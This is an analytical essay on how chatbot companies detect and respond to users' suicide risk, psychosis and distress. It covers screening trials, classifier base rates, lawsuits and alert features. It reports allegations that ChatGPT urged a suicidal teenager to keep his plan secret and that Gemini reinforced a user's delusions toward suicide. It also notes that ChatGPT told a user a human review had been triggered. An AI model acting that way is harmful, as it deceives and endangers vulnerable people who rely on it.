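The last row is more worrying. In *Potential Harms of Feedback After Web-Based Depression Screening*, Sikorski, Löwe and colleagues (2025) found that almost twice as many people had more frequent suicidal thoughts after seeing the standard page as after seeing none. If the page caused this, it affected about one in 17 people who read it. But the page may not be the cause, because the result is one of 16 comparisons in an analysis that the researchers planned after the trial had begun, it rests on a single question, and the difference was no longer significant at six months. The feedback did not appear to make depression worse or lead to wrong diagnoses. Even so, anyone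 who sends such messages should check how recipients are doing a month later.

A second trial, GET.FEEDBACK.GP, added a doctor. Staff screened patients for depression in the waiting rooms of 64 German practices and randomly assigned about 1,000 who scored 10 or more to three groups. In one group nobody received the result, in another only the doctor did, and in the third both doctor and patient did. *Cost-effectiveness of targeted feedback interventions after depression screening in primary care* (Kreis, König and colleagues, 2026) reports that the results came in closed envelopes just before the appointment. After six months, depression scores had fallen by 4.9 points when patients received their results and by 4.2 when nobody did, a difference that chance could explain. Women and people with a history of depression seemed to benefit more, but the trial was not designed to test this.

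An earlier trial with heart patients had been more encouraging. *Depression screening with patient-targeted feedback in cardiology* explains that doctors received the screening results in both groups, but patients received them in only one. According to *Patient involvement in developing a patient‐targeted feedback intervention after depression screening*, those patients were less depressed six months later. GET.FEEDBACK.GP tested whether this would work in general practice and did not confirm it, so the presence of a doctor cannot by itself explain the earlier success.

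A chatbot company therefore has little reason to expect that just telling users they show signs of depression will get them into treatment or make them feel better. German health insurance covers treatment, so cost is unlikely to explain the null results. The same message might do even less where users have to pay for it themselves.

Despite these trials, some findings about a person's mind may be useful to that person. *Benefits and harms of internet-based depression screening followed by automated feedback* (Sikorski, 2025) reports that 86% of the DISCOVER participants already thought they might be depressed. In interviews, 62% met the criteria for major depression, so many people's own suspicions were about as informative as the screening result. Someone who is becoming manic or deluded may have no such suspicion, so the finding would be news to them, although they might also be less willing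 to believe it.

The group without feedback had also answered nine questions about depression. In interviews with 26 participants, Sikorski found that the questions themselves had made some people recognize symptoms they had been ignoring. DISCOVER therefore compared two groups that had both examined their symptoms, only one of which received a result. A classifier may flag a chatbot user who has neither examined their symptoms nor received a result.

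The feedback in DISCOVER was also a one-time message. More than half of the people in the two feedback groups downloaded it, but only about a third clicked on its links or information boxes. A chatbot could ask what the user thinks of the finding, answer questions and return to the subject the next day. This might work better, but it needs its own trial, particularly given the possible effect on suicidal thoughts.

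Chatbot companies most often respond to suicide risk by urging the user to get help and listing emergency contacts. Neither trial tested this response. GET.FEEDBACK.GP excluded acutely suicidal patients. In DISCOVER, everyone who reported suicidal thoughts on more than half of the previous days saw a screen with this kind of message, whichever group they were in. The researchers thought it would be unethical to withhold the screen, so the trial cannot show whether it helped.

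## 2025: chatbot developers measure users' distress

A chatbot company can judge users' distress only from what they happen to write, whereas the questionnaire in the German trials has the same nine questions for everyone. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* estimated how many people send ChatGPT messages that suggest a mental health emergency. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed*, this was the first known release of such data by an AI firm of that size.

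### What OpenAI counted

OpenAI first wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, describing the signs of each problem and good and bad replies. Outside mental health experts reviewed the definitions. The company then estimated how often conversations with these signs occur in real ChatGPT use. The user counts below assume 800 million weekly users, the figure chief executive Sam Altman gave that month.

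| What OpenAI looked for | Share of users in a week | Approximate number of people | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis (losing touch with reality) or mania (abnormally high mood and energy) | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicide: explicit signs of possible planning or intent (for messages, also implicit signs and suicidal thoughts) | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
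| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

OpenAI did not count depression separately, because it thought its work on suicide already covered the most acute cases. It defines emotional reliance fairly strictly, as an exclusive attachment to the chatbot at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. But the published figure is for "potentially heightened levels" of attachment, which seems to be a less strict standard.

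The two figures in the suicide row use different definitions. The 0.15% covers only users who had a conversation with explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes messages that only hint at suicide.

OpenAI did not measure how many people turned to the chatbot for mental health help, though Windows Central described the 560,000 that way. Someone in a manic episode may, for example, be asking for help with a business plan.

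The figures also cover a single week. The yearly total would be much larger if different users were affected each week, and only a little larger if they were mostly the same ones. Some users appear in more than one row, so the rows can't be added together. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially as its definitions and methods improve, and that because these events are so rare, small differences in measurement can greatly affect the numbers.

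### What a flagged user learns

When Anthropic's suicide and self-harm classifier flags a conversation, Claude's website displays a banner with helplines. Anthropic explains in its help pages that a detection system separate from Claude produces the banner, which may appear when a conversation touches on distress, suicidal thoughts or self-harm. If the user dismisses the banner, it does not reappear for about two hours. Whether the user seeks help does not affect their account. Anthropic sends nothing from the conversation to the helplines or to Koko, the nonprofit that ran the earlier trials and now supplies the safety plan.

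So the banner is about the conversation, not the user's health. Anthropic says it would rather offer unneeded support than miss someone who could use it.

Anthropic's written protocol describes no response to an automated flag beyond the banner. Anthropic has a second procedure, for assessing how specific and imminent a suicide risk is, but the protocol reserves it for concerns that arrive by other routes, such as reports from users or referrals from third parties.

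Anthropic describes training Claude not to encourage delusions and testing whether it does, but doesn't describe a classifier or banner for them. A user who is losing touch with reality may therefore get a more careful reply without any sign that software detected a problem.

ChatGPT can respond to a sensitive conversation by changing the model that answers. OpenAI's October post mentions in half a sentence that the company had "re-routed" such conversations from other models to safer ones, and it describes no notice to the user. Switching models is easy to defend as a precaution, because a more careful answer does little damage if the message was misread. Doing it without telling users is harder to justify, because people who picked a particular model had a reason and may notice a change of tone without knowing the cause. A one-line notice that ChatGPT had moved a sensitive conversation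 to another model would explain the change without telling users that they seem ill.

Outsiders find these systems hard to compare. Partnership on AI (2026), a nonprofit of AI companies and civil society groups, notes that chatbots detect, evaluate and respond to risk in different and often opaque ways. It wants to develop industry-wide guidance, starting with suicide and self-harm.

### How many flags are right

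Neither OpenAI's post nor Anthropic's gives the error rates of the system that flags users. OpenAI does say in a footnote that it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of unsafe conversations. The share it catches is the system's recall, which doctors call sensitivity. False positives lower its precision, the share of flagged conversations that really are unsafe, also called positive predictive value.

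In a group of a million users, OpenAI's figure of 0.15% would put 1,500 at risk. A classifier with a sensitivity of 90% would flag 1,350 of them and miss 150. If its specificity, the share of people not at risk whom it correctly leaves unflagged, were 99%, it would also wrongly flag 1% of the other 998,500 users, or 9,985 people. These error rates are assumptions, not measurements of any company's system.

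| Assumed specificity | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12% |
| 99.9% | 1,350 | 999 | 57% |

Because so few users are at risk, a classifier that correctly clears 99% of those who are not is still wrong about most of the people it flags. If it made a tenth as many false positives, slightly more than half of its flags would be correct. Flags for psychosis and mania would be less reliable because only 0.07% of users are affected. With the same error rates, 6% of those flags would be correct, rising to 39% with the tenfold reduction in false positives.

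If human reviewers kept 90% of the correct flags and dismissed 90% of the false ones, the share of flags that are correct would rise from 12% to about 55%. But at 800 million weekly users, the less specific classifier would flag about nine million people a week. The small team that the Pulitzer Center described at OpenAI could review only a tiny fraction of these flags. A company with this many flags must either raise its threshold and miss more people, or let software respond alone.

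False flags also make the published prevalence figures hard to interpret. Suppose the 0.15% were simply the share of users flagged by a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity. Only about 500 of the 1,500 flags per million users would then be correct. OpenAI may have corrected for this, but it doesn't say in the post, and nobody outside the company can make the correction without the error rates.

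An accuracy percentage alone is of very little use here. In the lawsuit *Raine v. OpenAI*, the family cites OpenAI documentation for the claim that the company's moderation software detects self-harm content with up to 99.8% accuracy. If accuracy means the share of all decisions that are right, a system that never flagged anybody would score 99.85% on the million users in the example.

In the example, the classifier checks each user only once. Real systems check message after message, and twenty flags in a week are usually stronger evidence than one. But errors also repeat, because a classifier that misreads the first chapter of a novel about suicide will probably misread the second.

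### From suicidal talk to a suicide attempt

In the worked example, a flag is correct if the user is expressing a plan or an intention to die. Predicting whether that person will attempt suicide is a separate and much harder task.

In the 2015 figures for American adults, about one person attempted suicide for every seven who seriously considered it. If the 1,350 correctly flagged users resembled the adults who had considered it, roughly 190 of them would attempt suicide within a year. That is under 2% of everyone flagged by the less specific classifier and about 8% of everyone flagged by the more specific one. People who write about a plan are probably in more danger than people who have only considered suicide, so the real shares may be higher, but they would still be far too low to treat a flag as a prediction that someone will attempt suicide.

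Even with medical records, models built for prediction, like Vanderbilt's, made too many errors for health systems to use them much outside research. Facebook had neither medical records nor data on outcomes.

A chatbot company has far more text about each user than Facebook had, but its data has the same gap. The company can see when a user comes back the next morning, but a user who never comes back may have died, gone to a hospital, or switched to another chatbot. To learn whether its flags predict suicide attempts, a company would need to follow up with flagged users who agree to it, or link its data to health records with their consent. Until someone does this, a flag can justify asking users how they are or showing them a helpline, but it is weak grounds for acting against their wishes.

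### Tests of the chatbot's reply

Most of the numbers developers publish instead measure how well the chatbot replies. Anthropic's results from late 2025 show why the type of test matters.

| Share of appropriate replies about suicide and self-harm | Claude Opus 4.1 (older) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One message that shows clear risk | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| A conversation over several turns | 56% | 78% | 86% |
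| Taking over a real conversation with an older model | 36% | 73% | 91% |

On single messages, the older model scored almost as well as its successors. It did much worse when users revealed their situation gradually, as people tend to do. The single messages were also synthetic. The models refused less than 0.1% of harmless requests, such as questions about suicide prevention research, so their good scores did not come from refusing everything.

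OpenAI tested its updated GPT-5 model on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. The model complied with the company's guidelines in 91% of them, up from 77% for the previous version. For psychosis, mania and similar problems, compliance rose from 27% to 92%. The second increase is so large partly because OpenAI built the new tests around cases that its existing models were not yet handling ideally, as it explains in an addendum to GPT-5's safety documentation.

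OpenAI also asked clinicians to compare the new model's replies with those of the earlier GPT-4o. They found 52% fewer undesirable replies about suicide and 39% fewer about other serious mental health problems. But pairs of clinicians agreed only 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. If experts disagree on roughly a quarter of the replies, a score above 90% mostly means that the model follows OpenAI's own guidelines closely.

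All of this helps in deciding whether to let people talk to the chatbot, but it doesn't measure whether users were safer afterward. Nix reports on chatbots that spot distress but often fail to refer people to help, which suggests that detection was not the weakest part. Two families have made the same complaint in court.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. Their *First Amended Complaint* counts what they say the company's software recorded about him from September 2024 onward. These are allegations:

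- Adam mentioned suicide 213 times, and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times.
- The moderation software flagged 377 messages for self-harm. It scored 181 of them above 50% confidence and 23 above 90%.
- The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025.
- Adam's last photograph, which showed preparations for his suicide, scored 0%.
- OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation, although ChatGPT routinely refused requests for copyrighted text.

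The scores estimate how likely a message was to contain self-harm content, not how likely Adam was to die. The family describes what the software computed, and does not describe an employee reading the messages. Even so, this case is very different from the single ambiguous flag in the worked example because, according to the complaint, Adam told ChatGPT about several suicide attempts as they happened, and no classifier was needed to interpret that. The 0% score for the photograph suggests that the software judged the image without the months of messages before it, although the family says OpenAI could analyze whole conversations.

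According to the complaint, ChatGPT also told Adam what it had inferred, but told nobody else. When he asked a month before his death whether it would consider him suicidal, it answered that what he described was suicidal ideation. Later that month, the family says, he wrote that he wanted someone to discover what he was planning and try to stop him, and ChatGPT urged him to keep it between the two of them. Clinicians and researchers worry about breaking the confidence of a person who wants secrecy. If the complaint is accurate, Adam came close to asking for someone to be told.

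OpenAI answered in November 2025 that a full reading of the chat history shows ChatGPT did not cause the teenager's death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that, according to the company, the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The company also said he had told ChatGPT that he had recurring suicidal thoughts in the years before he used it.

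The earlier history is relevant to what caused his death, but it does not weaken the claim that OpenAI's systems had detected the danger. The 100 referrals do not weaken it either, since ChatGPT gave them because it had detected some risk. The real dispute between the two sides is whether repeating the same advice was enough once it had plainly not worked. The Koko trial offers modest evidence that a first prompt can lead people to a crisis service, but neither it nor the Dutch trial tested the effect of repeating a prompt a hundred times.

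On the day the family sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. It wrote that ChatGPT might point to a hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but after many messages give an answer that goes against the safeguards. This is a serious weakness when the chatbot's reply is the system's only response to risk. OpenAI has since added alerts to parents and to contacts chosen by users.

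The same month, Axios' *Parents sue OpenAI over teen's suicide* (2025) noted an op-ed by Laura Reiley, whose 29-year-old daughter had died by suicide after using ChatGPT as a therapist. Reiley asked whether chatbots should have to report conversations about self-harm. That question is harder for an adult like her daughter than for a 16-year-old living with his parents.

The Raine case is ongoing. In January 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered it to proceed together with a dozen other suits against OpenAI, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). In August Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). By December 1 there were 33 suits, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins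 San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central question is whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI argues, a service, which would spare the company the stricter standards of product liability law.

One of the newer suits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026, about six months after OpenAI published its improvements. His father alleges that ChatGPT did not end the conversation or alert emergency services when Mathias began to express suicidal thoughts.

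### Gavalas v. Google

Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old in Florida, died by suicide on October 2, 2025. His father sued Google in federal court in San Jose in March 2026. Bloomberg's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* (2026) summarizes the father's claim that two months of conversations with Google's chatbot Gemini led Gavalas from getting help with his writing to scouting a possible violent mission and then to suicide. O'Brien's *Google Gemini was a deadly 'AI wife' for this 36-year-old* (2026) reports that the planned attack was to take place near Miami International Airport.

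The complaint alleges that his account triggered 38 "sensitive query" flags related to self-harm and violence, and that Google did not intervene, according to AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google Gemini Wrongful Death 2026*. If Google did put both dangers under one label, a reviewer would have had to open the conversations to tell which one a flag referred to. The difference matters to therapists, who usually have more discretion when a patient is suicidal than when a patient threatens someone else.

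Google's *Our statement on the Gavalas lawsuit* says that Gemini told Gavalas it was an AI and repeatedly referred him to a crisis hotline. It also says that Google's models generally perform well in such conversations but are not perfect. The statement does not mention the flags, so it does not confirm that they existed or explain what Google does when one appears.

Both companies defend themselves by pointing to what the chatbot told the user. This defense is weaker in Gavalas's case than in Adam Raine's, because Adam knew he was suicidal, whereas Gavalas, by his father's account, had lost touch with reality. A hotline number is not much use to someone who doesn't believe he is ill, particularly when it comes from a chatbot that is reinforcing his delusion, as the suit alleges Gemini did by assuring Gavalas that his consciousness would leave his body.

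According to AI Law Wiki, Google had not filed its formal answer as of late April 2026, and the court had scheduled a case conference for June 2.

### Research that reports only totals

Companies also study conversations without trying to identify individual users. OpenAI did this for its prevalence figures, and Anthropic did it for the test in which Claude took over a conversation from an older model. Anthropic used real conversations in which people had expressed suicidal thoughts or other mental health struggles, and which they had shared anonymously through a feedback button. Both companies published percentages, and neither described any step for informing the people whose conversations it had studied.

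If the feedback conversations really are anonymous, Anthropic cannot contact those users and so has no duty to. In 1999, the National Bioethics Advisory Commission similarly distinguished untraceable tissue samples from coded ones, which can be linked back to a donor. OpenAI's figures look more like coded samples, because software has to group messages by account to calculate a share of weekly users. The analysts may see only code numbers, but OpenAI also runs the accounts and could presumably match those numbers to users.

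Developers still have good reasons to report only totals. Fewer employees read intimate messages, and no user receives an alarming note because of a classifier that is wrong most of the time. Results may also arrive weeks late. A message saying "you seemed suicidal in March" could do harm, since suicidal thoughts may have increased among people who saw the standard feedback in the DISCOVER trial.

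Graham and colleagues would go further and say that people who only analyze stored data owe nothing to the people it describes. Their argument depends on the researcher being a stranger to the donors. A company that analyzes its own chatbot's conversations is not a stranger, because the chatbot may talk to the same person later that day.

Wolf and colleagues objected to removing identities merely to avoid the question of disclosure. A fair test is whether the company would still remove the names if it could never owe anyone anything. For a study of suicidal conversations it probably would, because privacy is reason enough. The answer would be no if the company kept names for every other purpose, such as advertising or banning accounts, and removed them only when it studied distress.

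Even if a company has good reasons to publish only a total, the total does not help the people counted in it, so publishing it cannot fulfil a duty to them. A live system that checks the same conversations while the user is still there can. A user who had already seen a helpline banner would gain little from learning later that a study had counted them. The harder cases are conditions that a company counts but has no specific response to. Once OpenAI had estimated that 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, it could expect hundreds of thousands of such users every week. The Presidential Commission would call that an anticipatable finding and expect a plan for it. Retraining the model to stop agreeing with delusions is a reasonable start, and it probably helps future users more than late messages would help past ones.

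UK Biobank tells people when they join that they will not hear about individual results from later research. Chatbot companies could also tell new users that they study conversations in bulk and that nobody will contact users about the findings. Otherwise, some users may take silence to mean that they are fine, as volunteers do after a research scan. Others may believe that help is on its way, as Allan Brooks did when ChatGPT told him that his distress had triggered a human review.

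## 2025 and 2026: alerting parents and chosen contacts

Since May 2026, adults who use ChatGPT have been able to name one person for OpenAI to contact in a crisis. If a user's messages suggest a risk of suicide, OpenAI's staff may read the conversation and then notify that person. Parents of teenagers have been able to get alerts from OpenAI since September 2025 and from Meta since early 2026.

In research ethics terms, an alert to a parent or chosen contact returns a result to someone other than the person it concerns. Wolf and colleagues wanted researchers to tell the participant directly and let the participant decide whether to tell a doctor too. A company that alerts a third party can claim the user's consent only if the user agreed beforehand, so the exact terms of that agreement matter.

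### Trusted Contact, step by step

OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, a help page, sets out how the feature works:

1. An adult with a personal account nominates one other adult.
2. ChatGPT sends that person an invitation explaining the role. The feature starts only if they accept within a week. If they don't, the user can nominate someone else.
3. If automated monitoring detects talk of suicide that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch with the contact and suggests ways to start the conversation.
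4. Trained reviewers read the conversation and decide whether the concern is serious. OpenAI aims to do this in under an hour.
5. If they decide that it is, the contact receives a short message with the general reason for concern and a request to check in. It contains nothing the user wrote.

The user therefore hears about the flag before the contact does. OpenAI also promises not to send the conversation for this review unless the user has been warned. But anyone who nominates a contact accepts that a stranger may read some of their most private messages.

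Unlike the reviewer, the contact can call the user and ask. OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* advises contacts to ask plainly about suicide and notes that research shows the question does not increase suicidal thoughts. A novelist whose draft set off a false alert can clear it up in one phone call. However, the contact knows nothing about what the user wrote, so they have little idea how urgent the call is.

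OpenAI also advises contacts who can't reach the user to consider trying another trusted person, and to call the emergency services if they think the user is in immediate danger. This is sensible advice, but the police may then visit a user who only agreed to tell one friend. Users should know this when they nominate someone, since many of Koko's users feared a police visit.

The one-hour target is much shorter than the 12 hours that Nock's expert panel allowed researchers for imminent risk. But it is only a target, and OpenAI warns users that the feature is not an emergency service.

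### Alerts to parents

The parental alerts came first. They followed the lawsuit by Adam Raine's parents, according to heise online's *ChatGPT introduces optional trusted contact for mental health crises*. A parent and a teenager link their ChatGPT accounts when one accepts the other's invitation. Linking turns the alerts on by default, according to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*. Either can unlink the accounts at any time, but the parent is notified if the teenager does.

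At first, the alerts covered only self-harm. They now also cover signs of disordered eating and, since July 2026, cases in which OpenAI bans the teenager's account for violent activity. According to an update in the Swedish edition of the announcement, OpenAI's *Vi presenterar föräldrainställningar* (2025), the violence alerts should not apply to fiction, gaming, political discussion or general anger.

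Meta offers alerts to parents who use Instagram's supervision tools. In February, Meta's *New Alerts to Let Parents Know if Their Teen May Need Support* (2026) announced alerts about teens' Instagram searches. In July, Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026) announced that the alerts also cover teens' conversations with its chatbot, Meta AI.

| Alert | What sets it off | Human check | Warning to the user |
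|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, chosen contact | Talk of suicide that suggests a serious concern | Trained reviewers | Before the review |
| ChatGPT, parent | Serious self-harm concern, signs of disordered eating, or a ban for violence | Trained reviewers for self-harm and eating; the process for bans may differ | None described |
| Meta AI, parent | A clear reference to self-harm, even a subtle one | A person reviews every flagged chat | None described |
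| Instagram search, parent | Several searches for suicide or self-harm terms in a short time | None described | Families heard about the alerts before they began |

Unlike the others, the Instagram alert reports what the teenager did rather than what someone concluded from it. The parent learns that their child repeatedly searched for these terms and has to work out why. In the terms Shen and colleagues use for phone data, this is closer to processed data than to a result. The company is claiming less, and a teenager who was researching a school essay can explain the alert more easily than a message saying that reviewers think she may hurt herself.

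Both companies would rather send some false alerts than miss a teenager in danger. OpenAI wrote in *Introducing parental controls* (2025) that it is "better to act and alert a parent" than to stay silent. Meta alerts the parent even when its reviewers cannot tell what the teenager meant. Wolf and colleagues say researchers should withhold a finding if nobody can establish its importance, but a parent can often establish the importance of an alert by asking the teenager. That makes Meta's policy reasonable in a home where the teenager can answer honestly.

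### What the user agrees to, and what they don't

Trusted Contact meets several of the conditions for consent in research. The user can choose a contact in advance, while calm. The contact must also agree, which goes further than most research rules. The user can remove the contact at any time, although OpenAI tells the contact. The message to the contact contains little more than it needs to.

Users have less choice about which findings are shared. Wolf and colleagues wanted participants to choose which kinds of findings to receive, and genetics laboratories let patients decline the search for secondary findings. An adult can nominate a contact to be alerted about suicide risk, but not about anything else. Parents get alerts about self-harm, disordered eating and violence together, so a teenager who would accept alerts about self-harm but not about eating has to accept all of them or unlink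 the account.

Trusted Contact also has no setting for users who want to know that ChatGPT flagged them but don't want anyone else to know. Research studies normally tell only the participant. ChatGPT could easily offer this option, because it already warns the user and would only have to skip notifying the contact.

Users can choose who hears about a flag, but OpenAI monitors conversations across ChatGPT even if they nominate nobody. Those conversations can also reveal much more than suicide risk. For *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, Wang, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had one AI model play 240 users with profiles from a US health survey, and had another try to recover the profiles from the chats. All but one of the chats exposed at least one sensitive fact about mental health, such as how severe the person's depression was or whether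 they took medication. The users were simulated, so the exact figure may not hold for real people, but it suggests how much a company could infer if it chose to look.

### Consent given when well

Nominating a trusted contact is a small version of a psychiatric advance directive, in which a person who is well records which treatments they would accept, and often whom clinicians should contact, in case they later become too ill to decide. The personal safety plan that Nock's panel wanted researchers to agree on with each participant is another small version.

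An advance directive normally takes effect once clinicians find that the patient can't make the decision. Nobody assesses this for a ChatGPT user, and many suicidal people can still make decisions. The justification for an alert therefore has to be that the user asked for it and hasn't changed their mind, not that they have lost the ability to choose.

US states differ on whether patients can revoke an advance directive while they are too ill to decide. OpenAI lets users remove a contact at any time. This protects someone who has since broken up with the person they nominated, but it also lets a user in crisis cancel a plan they made for such a crisis. OpenAI's announcement doesn't cover whether users who remove the contact after being warned of a possible alert can stop one that reviewers are already considering. Users need to know this because they are most likely to try removing the contact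 right after the warning.

Trusted Contact also leaves out the conditions that advance directives suit best. Someone with bipolar disorder may know from experience that they feel wonderful during a manic episode and ignore any warning. While well, they might want ChatGPT to tell their sister if they start writing at 4 a.m. about a plan to sell the house. OpenAI already looks for signs of mania and psychosis to measure how common they are, but users can't ask for an alert about them. Caution is reasonable, since flags for these conditions are probably wrong more often than flags for suicide risk. But a user who has had several episodes is at far higher risk than the average user, so a flag on their account is more likely to be right. By asking for alerts, they would also accept the risk of a false alarm. The woman in Kim's example who asked researchers to text her when she was near bars had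 a similar claim to the help she requested.

### A teenager's interest and a parent's

A parent has a strong claim to be told that a child may be suicidal, because the parent can remove the means of suicide, find a doctor and stay home that night. If the complaint in his parents' lawsuit is accurate, Adam Raine wanted someone to discover his plan, and an alert would have reached people who could stop him. OpenAI lets parents turn the alerts off, which is more permissive than the rule Wolf and colleagues proposed for cases where a child has a life-threatening condition.

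Teenagers have their own interest in privacy. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Launches Parental Controls for ChatGPT After Teen's Death* (2025) reports that Jonas, who leads OpenAI's work on young users, described the alerts as a way to give parents enough information to start a conversation while respecting the child's privacy and autonomy. Leaving out the transcript helps protect that privacy, because a parent who learns only that reviewers saw a serious concern does not also learn that their child is gay or has been skipping school.

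Alerting a parent helps much less if the parent is the reason for the distress. A girl who tells a chatbot that she wants to die because her stepfather hits her would be in more danger if the alert went to him. A reviewer who read the conversation might notice this, but neither OpenAI nor Meta describes what the reviewer should do then, or any way to send the alert to someone else. Meta AI encourages teenagers in distress to talk to a parent or another trusted adult, such as a counselor. The alerts could offer the same choice by letting a teenager name an aunt or a school counselor as a second recipient when the accounts are linked. Reviewers could then alert that person instead if the conversation gave them reason to think the parent was a danger.

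Unlinking the accounts does little to protect a teenager who fears a parent, because OpenAI notifies the parent. OpenAI has a reason for this rule, since a suicidal teenager could otherwise switch off the alerts without the parent knowing. But the rule makes a teenager's right to withdraw weaker than an adult's, especially for teenagers with the most to fear at home.

### What users say they want

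The most relevant survey, *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026), questioned 202 US adults with recent mental health problems who had used AI for emotional support. About half had had suicidal thoughts in the past year, and 71% were in therapy or taking psychiatric medication. The most common reason for turning to AI, given by 62%, was not wanting to burden or worry another person. About a fifth were afraid of what might happen if they told a professional. One worried that if she went into hospital, there would be nobody to watch her husband, who has Alzheimer's disease.

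An alert to a friend does what most of these people were trying to avoid. Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, found the same fear of being a burden among 53 people who had used AI in a mental health crisis. Yet the 16 mental health experts they interviewed considered human connection essential in a crisis. People can be wrong about how a friend would feel about being asked for help, so these findings conflict less than they seem to.

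Varadarajan and colleagues also asked participants to rank six replies to a user who says they are thinking of killing themselves. The favorite was to acknowledge what the user said and then show standard crisis resources. Immediate connection to a human divided people, with 22% ranking it first and 25% last. The researchers then measured how far each person preferred replies that offered resources or a human to replies that continued the conversation:

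| Participants | Average preference for resources or a human, in rank places |
|---|---|
| No suicidal thoughts in the past year | 1.30 |
| Suicidal thoughts in the past year | 0.54 |
| Two or more markers of risk | 0.07 |

Those at highest risk were roughly indifferent, not opposed. The measure also combines offering a helpline number with having a human take over, and participants were not asked about a contact they had picked in advance. These results are a reason to let people choose, but only weak evidence that they would refuse.

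*From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support* (2026) cites a survey of US adults who had used a chatbot in a crisis. Most wanted as much help as possible, including referrals, and worried less about potential harms.

The gentlest part of Trusted Contact, encouraging users to reach out to their contact before OpenAI does, also has some support. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, people whose chatbot had suggested talking to a friend, relative or peer were more likely to report contacting someone they trusted. Suggestions of professional or crisis support had no detectable link with contacting anyone. This is only a correlation, and people with good friends may be more likely to prompt the first kind of suggestion.

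Privacy researchers have studied different recipients. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) had 300 US ChatGPT users each rate 30 imaginary cases in which someone received their conversations. On average, users rated the sharing 38 out of 100 for appropriateness. Ratings did not differ detectably between hospitals, insurers and technology companies, or between advertising and assessing mental health as the purpose. They did depend on whether the user knew about the sharing, whether the data were anonymous, and whether identifying details had been removed.

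An alert can't be anonymous, since the contact has to know whom to call, so the remaining factors are whether users know about the monitoring and whether they consent to it. Ratings were about four points lower when users were not informed than when they were asked in advance, but informing users without asking them produced about the same ratings as asking. The effects are small, and the study did not include family and friends as recipients, so it can't show that people don't care who gets an alert. It does suggest that telling users about monitoring is worth doing even when a company won't let them opt out.

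Many users don't know what to expect. For *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 US adults who used chatbots for mental health support. Seven thought health privacy law such as HIPAA protected their conversations, which it generally does not. Thirteen feared that employers, insurers or other third parties would get their conversations, and 13 never read privacy policies. Nine wanted the chatbot to notice when a conversation turned to mental health and offer privacy options then.

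Ten of the 21 hid or disguised personal details. One woman in her sixties or seventies asked the chatbot to treat her problems as those of a character in a book. A reviewer trained to dismiss fiction could easily dismiss her messages. Nobody has measured whether alerts make more people hide or disguise personal details, but if they do, monitoring will get worse at finding the people it is meant to help.

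A later experiment tested which controls make people more willing to confide. In *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026) showed 354 US users descriptions of nine controls. The ability to delete what they had said helped most, though many doubted that deletion would work. An alert is hard to reconcile with the wish to delete, because a friend who received one could still remember it after the user deleted the conversation.

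### Uptake and accuracy

Trusted Contact depends on people setting it up before they need it. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reported that the setup may be hard for someone in crisis. Users also need someone to nominate, and 40% of the people Varadarajan and colleagues surveyed said one reason they used AI was that they had nobody they trusted to talk to.

Other users have people close to them but don't confide in them. *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (Chatterjee, 2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, whose mother, Laura Reiley, wrote about her death. Rottenberg told the chatbot about her suicidal thoughts but not her therapist, her parents or her best friend. Trusted Contact did not exist then, and it could have helped her only if she had been willing, on a better day, to let one of them know. OpenAI could make users more likely to agree to this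 by asking every adult once, early on, whether they want to nominate someone.

Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) describes an outside test of the parental alerts by Common Sense Media, an advocacy group that OpenAI had consulted when designing the controls. OpenAI disputed the findings. Two alerts from 450 prompts is a worrying result for a company that says it would rather alert a parent than stay silent, although the miss rate depends on how many of the prompts deserved an alert.

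OpenAI and Meta could settle much of this by publishing how many adults have nominated a contact, how many alerts have been sent, how long alerts take in practice, and how many are mistaken. Their announcements and help pages don't include these figures or any information about what happened to users after an alert. Koko asked its users five hours after flagging them, and either company could ask the user and the recipient separately a few days after an alert. Asking separately is essential for teenagers, because a parent who reacted violently is unlikely to report that the alert made things worse.

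## 2026: when companies report users to the police

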